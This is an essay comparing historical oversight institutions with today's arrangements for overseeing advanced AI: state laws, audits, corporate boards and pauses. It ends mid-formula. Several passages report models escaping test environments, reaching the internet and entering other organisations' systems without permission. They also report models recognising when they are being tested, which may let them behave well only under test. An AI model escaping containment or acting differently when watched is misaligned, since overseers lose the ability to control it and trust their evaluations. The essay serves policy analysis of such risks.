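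The evidence on whether agencies become safer with age is mixed. In 1967 the economist Anthony Downs wrote that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reply that politicians close an agency only after learning how well it works, so a new agency should be fairly safe and the risk should not simply fall with age. The record of international organisations fits Downs's view better. Half of those that died did so within 20 years of their founding, and the survivors' prospects improved after about 30 years. None of this refutes Bernstein, who predicted only that old regulators would be feeble, because a feeble regulator that offends nobody might last a very long time.

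### Constitutions and international organisations

If half of all constitutions end within 19 years, the risk of ending is about 3.6% a year, close to the rate for Lewis's agencies. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, an earlier paper by Elkins and colleagues, puts the average lifespan at 17 years. By 2014 only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years, according to The Local. The 2007 version of that paper treats ambitious presidents and prime ministers as a principal threat, and finds that wars and other crises also destabilise constitutions.

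Elkins and colleagues link a constitution's longer life to its being inclusive, flexible and specific. An inclusive constitution comes from an elected assembly or a referendum and gives much of the population a say in politics. A flexible one is easy to amend or open to reinterpretation by courts. A specific one goes into detail. *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, by Ginsburg and Melton, explains that people who cannot adjust a rigid constitution will eventually replace it. Constitutions also last longer in countries where courts can review laws, which is some evidence that a means of correction helps the larger system survive.

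The US Constitution is short, hard to amend and the work of a small group, so by these standards it should not have lasted this long. One exception does not refute a statistical pattern, but the pattern does not prove that detail, easy amendment and wide participation make constitutions last. A peaceful, united country may find it easier both to agree on an inclusive constitution and to keep it.

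International organisations with members all over the world outlasted regional ones, and European organisations were about seven times as likely to die. Technical bodies, such as those that set postal or telegraph standards, also tended to last, probably because states found them useful and had little reason to fight over them. *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 deaths of major bodies since 1815, and major bodies died at a much lower rate than minor ones. A large membership may protect an organisation, but successful organisations also attract members, so large membership could be a result of success rather than a cause.

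### Alive but not working

These counts don't measure whether an institution did its job. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech and lasted 41 years, more than twice the typical lifespan. It was in force when police arrested Vavilov and universities dismissed the geneticists. A European conference on railway standards formally survived the First World War, but France and Germany deadlocked it from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938. Only about half of international economic organisations are functioning, and the rest are defunct or exist in little more than name.

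American agencies can end up in the same condition. Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE’s Final Failure* reports that officials working for Elon Musk put almost all the staff of AmeriCorps, which runs community service programmes, on leave in 2025. AmeriCorps still existed in law, so a count like Lewis's would have included it as a surviving agency.

The end of an organisation can also be harmless. Almost half of the international organisations that ceased to exist had merged with another body or had a successor that took over some of their work. Lewis's count also excludes advisory bodies and the offices of inspectors general, which include many of the oversight bodies that matter most here.

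### Would people choose to live under a checker?

In laboratory experiments, researchers can watch people choose an institution and change one rule at a time. In 2006 the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had 84 people play a game for money in seven groups of 12. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication with 1,008 people in seven European countries.

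The game has 30 rounds. In each round, every player joins one of two communities, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into that community's fund. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.6 and divide it equally among the community's members. In a community of ten, a player who contributes a token gets back only 0.16 tokens. Each player does best by contributing nothing, but everyone gains if everyone contributes.

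Each player then receives another 20 tokens. In one community, players keep them. In the other, members see what each person contributed and can spend the tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on punishment takes three from its target.

In the first round of the original experiment, only 37% of players chose the community with punishment, and they earned less than the others, 39 tokens against 44. By the last round, 93% had joined it. They were contributing 19 of their 20 tokens and earning 51, while players in the other community contributed 3 and earned 42.

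The result held up well. Five of the seven laboratories met every standard that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of players ended up in the community with punishment, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than players in the community without it. In the first round, members of the community with punishment earned less in all seven places.

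The game makes founding an institution look easier than it is. Players could see within minutes that the community with punishment was pulling ahead, whereas it may take years to show that a regulator is worth its cost. The players were also equals, so anyone could punish anyone, and nobody could dismiss a critic the way a Chinese emperor could.

A standing checker also costs money when there is nobody to punish. Another experiment modelled this more closely by letting players pay in advance into a fund for punishing free riders. The fund became popular only when it was also used to punish players who contributed to the common project but would not pay into the fund. This may be why compulsory fees, like the one that supports the American audit board, work better than voluntary ones.

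Newer experiments suggest that the kind of punishment matters. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (December 2024) compares groups of four whose members could cut one another's earnings with groups whose members could only show disapproval. Disapproval did less to maintain cooperation, which is discouraging for watchdogs whose only power is to publish reports. Words can still help. In an earlier experiment cited in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), groups of five contributed much more once they could send anonymous messages, with no penalty attached.

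*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports that people can cooperate less when outsiders are paid to punish them. In one experiment, 399 people who stood to receive a share of someone else's money chose whether a punisher would watch the division. Although they wanted the other person to share more, 42.5% picked a paid punisher, the most popular choice. The players in the 2006 game had 30 rounds to learn which community worked. People who must choose an institution without that experience may choose badly.

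### Leaving something for the next group

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people would protect a resource for strangers who could never repay them. Each generation of five players shares a pool of 100 units, and each player may take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next generation. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation, there is an 80% chance that another follows.

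When players decided individually, 68% took a fair share of 10 units or fewer, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that reached a second generation, only four had a pool left, and none had one by the fourth. When the players voted and everyone received the median of the five proposals, all 20 pools survived to the end.

Arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose fair players take 10 units, greedy ones take 20, and one greedy player is enough to empty the pool. If 68% of people are fair, a random group of five has only a 15% chance of containing no greedy player. But it has an 81% chance of containing at least three fair players, who can outvote the rest. Voting also reassured people that others would not exploit them, and the share of fair players rose to 88%, which raises the chance of a fair majority to 99%.

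The vote had to bind everyone. In another version, three players were bound by a vote among themselves and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound all five players, but only 1.5% did when it bound three.

FORRT's *Cooperating with the future*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists one successful attempt, in 2018. That attempt was part of a project in which 8 of 21 prominent findings failed to replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do Social Science Research Findings Published in Nature and Science Replicate?* Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) ran a similar game with 415 people and a stricter limit of 40 units, reported in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*. Generations refilled the pool 17% of the time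 without voting and 88% with it. When players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50, the rates were 23% and 85%.

These players voted directly on how much to take. Balmford and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which elected representatives made the decisions and cooperation fell. The experimenters also imposed the voting rule, and no generation could repeal it. The game therefore shows how a binding vote can preserve a resource, but it doesn't show how people keep such a rule in place.

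### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

All three kinds of evidence suggest that new institutions are vulnerable. Many international organisations shut down while still young, and the community with punishment lost money at first. NASA's new safety office never got the authority that a presidential commission had recommended. Founders may therefore need to secure money and legal powers for the first years, before the benefits are visible.

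Both the cases and the experiments also show that a check does little if the most powerful people can opt out. In the experiments, two players outside the vote were enough to ruin most pools, and the Council of Constance could not make popes keep to its timetable.

The experimental and historical evidence differ on how willingly people accept checks. Most players moved to the community where others could punish them, while emperors, popes and companies often resisted checks. The most likely reason is that a player who accepted the risk of punishment also gained the right to punish everyone else, whereas an emperor who accepted criticism gave up some power and got much less in return.

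Statistically, constitutions that are easy to amend last longer, but easy change can also remove safeguards. In 411 BC, the Athenian assembly needed only a vote to suspend the suit that protected its democracy. The statistics are consistent with such losses, because a constitution can outlive an amendment that cripples its courts. It might be best to make most rules easy to change and the rules that protect oversight bodies hard to change, but none of these studies tests that combination.

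None of these studies measures the share of mistakes that an institution corrects. In the pool game, everyone knew at least roughly what would count as a mistake, and no player had to uncover a hidden one. To measure the share outside the laboratory, researchers would need to know how many mistakes there were, including those that nobody reported. The Gujarat experiment found this out for false pollution readings by having engineers repeat the measurements. Doing the same for a government's decisions would be much harder.

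## How do today's institutions for overseeing AI compare with the historical ones?

Most institutions for overseeing advanced AI are less than four years old, so no one yet knows what share of developers' mistakes they correct. A few have already faced a real test, but for now we can mostly compare their designs by asking who chooses the checker, who pays, what the checker may see and what happens when it objects.

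### Governments that test but seldom forbid

In November 2023, Britain set up a government institute to test advanced AI. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the science ministry and tests, for example, whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Both rely on agreements with developers for early access to models, and neither has the power to block a release.

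The institutes are good at noticing and reporting problems. In 2025 the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web. By OpenAI's account, an attacker could combine them to take over a user's session about half the time, and the company fixed them within one business day. But these flaws threatened OpenAI's own customers, so the company had a strong reason to fix them. The institutes could only advise a company to delay a profitable model, even if that were the right remedy.

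The American government has found another way to stop a model, which is to use export controls. In June 2026, the month President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for examining models before release, the Commerce Department used these controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. This was a strong remedy, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the scheme. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the department was correcting a mistake or going too far.

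### An accord without an enforcer

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checking. Each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

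The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They also promised to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and to "aim" for a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also hire them a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may have to accept the job without knowing which standards they will apply.

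Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor. The accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but a company breaks no law by ignoring its auditor. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that mislead consumers, which might include those that break public promises about safety. However, its chairman is also a vice chairman of the task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies.

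INPO, the American nuclear industry's own inspectorate, shows that a private arrangement can be strict, but INPO inspected every plant and had the backing of a government regulator. Under the AI responsibility accord, AI companies have promised only to meet regularly and set standards. Even that may put them at legal risk, because they compete with one another. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing the companies of coordinating to slow AI development.

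### What the state laws require

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's in stages over 2027 and 2028. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

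Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Campaigners wanted audits in the California and New York laws too, but the requirement was dropped from both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In September 2026 California instead began to regulate the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors will have to register with the state by 2029, may not evaluate their own earlier work, and must turn down clients with whom they have a conflict of interest. Companies still don't have to hire an auditor, though an audit may help them if they are sued.

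From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an auditor each year. The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, but the company can make it read documents on the premises and forbid it to take notes. The fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the act doesn't stop the company from choosing a more agreeable auditor the following year. It also doesn't require anyone to check the auditor's work by repeating it, which engineers did in the Gujarat experiment.

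The weakest step is probably the auditor's judgement of whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, which are largely to publish a framework and follow it. Because the company writes the framework, an honest auditor could approve a company that carefully follows weak rules. Shipyards that build American submarines, by contrast, do not write their own safety requirements.

The audit report goes to the company, which has 30 days to publish it and send it to two state offices. The company may first remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger security, but it has to explain what kind of material it removed. The state gets the same redacted version, so officials may never see the most important passages.

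If a company breaks its own framework, the Illinois attorney general can sue for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If following the framework meant delaying a model that would earn $10 million, paying the fine would be cheaper, unless the publicity drove customers away. The state cannot stop a model because of a bad audit. New York's maximum fines are the same, but its legislature originally set them ten times higher and reduced them before the law took effect, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

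New York has no compulsory audit, but it comes closest to having a standing regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and makes large developers share its costs, much as public companies must fund the American audit board. Developers must tell the office who owns them and, as in the other two states, normally send a summary every three months of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of models. The office can also write rules that require more reporting, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

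Both states have also tried to keep a lasting record of incidents. Each year, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, officials must publish anonymized information about the incidents they have reviewed and recommend any changes to the law.

### Near misses that nobody has to report

Those yearly reports may not contain much, because in New York and Illinois most events count as critical safety incidents only if someone is injured or killed or a catastrophic risk materialises. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to escape control. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

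Some of the most informative recent incidents would probably fall outside this definition. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments. Nobody is known to have been hurt. Airline safety improved partly because pilots report near misses, but the state laws let companies choose whether to report most AI near misses.

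California may change this. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to consider widening the definition to include cases in which a developer loses control of a model. He also asked them to consider placing independent inspectors inside developers' offices and requiring an emergency shutoff for the most capable models. Their recommendations were due in November.

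Employees can also give warnings. Illinois bars developers from punishing staff who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report problems anonymously within the company, send them monthly updates, and show the reports to directors every quarter. Directors then have less excuse for not knowing about a problem, though this requirement does not oblige them to act on it.

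### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for a federal AI regulator, none of which is law yet. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

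Any of these laws would provide the remedy that the state laws lack. But the Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, so having it oversee AI would resemble the old Atomic Energy Commission, or the Japanese ministry that both promoted and regulated nuclear power before Fukushima. A separate agency would avoid that conflict, but after the Supreme Court's June ruling the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will too.

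The proposals also need Republican support. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), about 31 House votes and 11 Senate votes short of overriding a veto. Some Republicans may join them. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible for much technology law, told reporters he hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

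### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Until governments can act, the power to stop a model lies mainly with the company that made it. OpenAI's founders tried to keep that power from people who would profit from its models. They gave control of the business to a nonprofit board that owed no duty to investors and could dismiss the chief executive.

On 17 November 2023 four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave the public no examples. Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five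 days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four who had voted against him left the board.

It is hard to say whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. Helen Toner, a former member, later said that he had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

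Whether or not OpenAI's board was right to dismiss Altman, it could not enforce its decision. It had the legal power to dismiss him, but the business depended on employees who could leave together and on an investor ready to hire them. The Council of Basel had a similar problem in 1439, when it deposed a pope whom most of Europe's rulers still recognised. OpenAI's directors might have kept more support if they had published their evidence, though employees with shares to sell would still have had a reason to want Altman back.

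In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a release. But all but one of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so most of the foundation's directors were overseeing themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained promises, including that directors would put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits when making decisions about safety. The attorneys general are a more independent check than the foundation's board because they don't work for OpenAI.

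### A trust and two pauses

Anthropic took a different approach in 2023 with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares in the company, choose their own successors and gradually gain the right to elect a majority of its directors. They cannot order the company to stop training a model, but the directors they elect can dismiss its chief executive. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Staff and investors could also side with the chief executive against the trustees, as they did against OpenAI's board.

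AI companies sometimes pause their own work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. On 20 September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what changed. The company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough, and the company reviews each model before staff may use it and again before release.

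A safety case rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, just as the US Navy makes a shipyard prove that a weld is good. But the Navy has separate offices that can refuse certification, whereas OpenAI writes the safety case, judges it and decides when a pause ends. Its pauses show that a leading developer will accept some delay after a frightening incident, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept a delay of many months while a competitor caught up.

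### Who can see and who can stop

| | Who appoints the checker? | Who pays? | What may it see? | Can it stop a model? | What if the company ignores it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Government | Taxpayers | Models, by agreement | No | No automatic penalty |
| American centre | Government | Taxpayers | Models, by agreement | No, but its department has used export controls | Depends on the administration |
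| Auditors under the accord | Company | Company | Whatever the company agrees to show | No | No legal penalty |
| California officials | State | Taxpayers | Published frameworks, incident reports, regular risk summaries | No | Fine of up to $1 million |
| New York office | State | Large developers | The same, plus a statement of who owns the company | No | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
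| Illinois auditors | Company | Company | All that they reasonably need | No | Same fines, if the company broke its framework |
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI | Safety evidence on new models | Yes | Foundation can remove directors |
| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees | Presumably Anthropic | Notice of some major decisions | Only through directors it elects | It can replace those directors |

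Like federal inspectors general, most outside overseers of AI companies can report a problem but not stop it. Most of the overseers who can stop a model are inside the companies. If each of the five steps has to work, giving an outside body the power to correct problems would help more than hiring another set of auditors.

### Proposals that borrow from older industries

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan. The researchers looked at how other industries check safety and accounts, and they want auditors to examine a whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions, instead of one model at a time. They also want auditors to choose their own tests rather than confirm the results of the company's tests.

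They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend that leading developers adopt soon, auditors see more confidential information and take less on trust. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two levels, so an audit in 2027 could miss deliberate deception even if the auditor made no mistakes.

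To address the problem of payment, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American accounting board, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Any copy of that board should keep its compulsory fee but protect its members better.

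An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want some checks to run continuously and findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. Illinois requires an audit only once a year, which may be often enough to check a company's procedures but not to vouch for a particular model.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from compulsory audits. That is a reason to want evidence from trials, though it does not make them wrong. There may also be too few auditors at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. Auditing is also getting harder, according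 to Nat Purser of an institute that campaigns for compulsory audits. Purser told AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that as models become more powerful, it is harder to understand "why they're doing what they're doing".

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy. It recommends "trust but verify", in which companies publish safety information and outsiders check it. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and independent researchers, and collecting reports of harm after a model's release. That autumn, California adopted much of the publishing and whistleblower protection in SB 53, but did not require outside checks.

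### Could early rules do harm?

Some critics fear that early rules will protect today's largest companies. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that the Illinois bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, with AI companies' support. George Stigler, who thought industries usually seek regulation for their own benefit, would have been suspicious of that support.

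But companies may have supported the bill because it was mild, or because it resembled laws they already had to obey. The revenue threshold also spares small competitors the audits and most of the paperwork. However, a new company with rich investors could train a very capable model before it earns $500 million. It would still have to report critical incidents, but not publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. The accord is more likely than the state laws to entrench large companies, because six of them will set the standards without their smaller rivals.

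A more serious worry is that lawmakers will settle on the wrong standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together form a national standard in practice. All three measure a model by the amount of computing used to train it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after four years a developer could use about 1% of the computing to match a model that is only just covered today, and none of the main duties would apply.

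Bommasani and colleagues anticipated this. They warned that early choices are hard to undo, and advised lawmakers to plan for changing the thresholds and, if necessary, replacing the measure. The yearly reports in New York and Illinois give officials a regular chance to recommend such changes. But only the legislatures can change the threshold, and if they ignore the advice, the laws will become outdated.

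## Which historical lessons might fail for advanced AI?

Many proposals for overseeing AI copy older industries, and critics say AI is too different for this to work. They have argued most about nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the common objections. Critics object that software is harder for inspectors to detect than uranium, and that AI has uses throughout the economy, not just as a weapon. They also point out that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Finally, governments agreed that the nuclear danger was real after the bombing of Hiroshima, but they have not reached such an agreement about AI.

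Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if it fails in some respects. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead and rejected it. Rivals may reject an AI treaty for the same reason, even if AI is very unlike uranium.

This is a fair defence of studying history, but to decide which old institutions to copy, lawmakers also need to know what made each one work and whether the same condition holds for AI. Older institutions usually had time to act, a chance to learn from the first disaster, human checkers, and rulers who eventually died. Advanced AI may change all of these.

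### Can correction keep up?

If it takes 24 months to find a fault, agree on a remedy and put it into force, and developers release a new generation of models every 4 months, six generations will pass before the remedy takes effect. By then, it may no longer fit the models in use. Such a delay is realistic, since Illinois passed its audit law in 2026 but the first audits are not due until 2028.

The models also change a great deal in that time. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. This length has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Over 24 months, tasks would become about 11 times as long at the earlier rate and 64 times as long at the newer one.

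METR also estimated that AI capabilities inside Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up.

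Naam disputes this picture in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that tests exaggerate what AI can do in messy, real work. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. If Naam is right, checkers have more time than those forecasts suggest. But a model unreliable on long research projects may still be able to break into a computer system, as some did in 2026.

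AI may speed up checking too. In one test, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This could help because scientists get little credit for reproducing results. However, rerunning a paper's code on its own data would not reveal that someone had invented the data. Automatic checks can also be too easy to pass. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed its tests.

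Faster testing also does not speed up the slow parts of government. Suppose technical tests take 8 of the 24 months, and hearings, drafting and appeals take the other 16. If AI makes the tests ten times faster, the total falls only to 16.8 months, and four generations still pass.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to help with monitoring, but probably not enough to keep up if training accelerates (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). He has proposed that developers agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests basing these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This measure ignores the later stages of training, and scores from different companies are hard to compare (Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).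 Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause development so that safety research can keep up (The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*).

Both companies suggest that development should sometimes wait for the checkers. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long a model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it, and to state in advance which checks must be finished before the next step. There are much older examples. In Athens, a citizen's oath suspended a decree until a court had ruled, and the US Navy does not certify a submarine while evidence about its safety is missing. The speed argument is therefore strongest against institutions that let a product go ahead while they investigate. If the product has to wait, a slow check adds delay and expense but still finishes in time, though it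 is difficult to get every competitor to wait.

### What if the first disaster is the last?

The US Navy created its submarine safety programme after the *Thresher* sank, and American power companies founded their own inspectorate after Three Mile Island. Both disasters left people able to learn from them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines how AI might contribute to human extinction, a collapse of civilisation beyond repair, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. An institution founded after one of these irreversible outcomes, if anyone could still found one, would be useless.

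They do not estimate how likely these outcomes are. They also stress that even an unprecedented disaster need not be permanent, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why attempts to intervene, adapt and recover would all fail. Smaller accidents may well come first and lead to reforms, as the escapes from test environments did in 2026, but developers cannot count on such warnings. METR reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of whether they behave as intended from tests of their abilities, often because the test environment looks fake. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, the tests it recognised would not reveal how it behaves otherwise.

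People have sometimes taken precautions before any disaster happened. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried cancer-causing genes. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. Most agreed. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and the NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October.

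About 150 people, nearly all life scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They recommended keeping the pause until laboratories had suitable safeguards, with stricter ones for riskier experiments. The new committee first met straight after the conference and turned the recommendations into detailed rules, which the NIH issued in June 1976. The rules applied to institutions that received NIH money for such research, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. Private companies followed them voluntarily.

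On the evening the NIH announced the rules, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do this research in the city at all. A citizens' board then met twice a week through the autumn and questioned the scientists. According to Issues in Science and Technology, residents asked for regular laboratory inspections and a biohazards committee, which went beyond the federal rules. The city adopted its own law in February 1977 and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

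Starting in 1978, the NIH relaxed its rules as evidence grew that most experiments were less dangerous than people had feared. It also added more non-scientists to the committee. In the 1980s the committee turned to gene therapy, which treats patients by altering their genes, and in 1990 it approved the first authorised American trial. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, was reviewing the same trials, so in 1997 the NIH took away the committee's power to approve them. The committee still discussed unusual trials in public.

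Two years later, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in Pennsylvania. The NIH then found that researchers running trials with the same type of virus had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. In 2019 the NIH ended the committee's reviews of gene therapy, again because other bodies did the same work. It renamed the committee and gave it the broader job of advising on new biotechnology.

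The committee's history shows that people can set up an oversight body before a disaster and loosen its rules as they learn more. The rules may not have prevented an epidemic, though, because the danger may always have been small. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the pause as an overreaction.

An earlier attempt, in 1939, went worse. The physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, but some refused because they wanted the credit. Several journals later agreed to hold papers back, but Soviet physicists noticed the papers had stopped appearing and took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible.

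The biologists had an important advantage over Szilard, because many depended on the same funder. Berg wrote in 2008 that most of them had also worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many later biologists worked for companies. AI companies have rich investors and strong rivals, so their position is more like that of the physicists in 1939. Precautions would be easier to enforce if governments controlled something that every developer needs. Some of the works in Hatz's review suggest controlling the advanced chips used for training, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. But controlling chips would do little about a dangerous model that someone had already released for anyone to copy.

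### When AI checks AI

Developers already use AI models to judge other models' work, since people cannot read it all. Using a rival's model would avoid a conflict of interest, but the two models might still make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as

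*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

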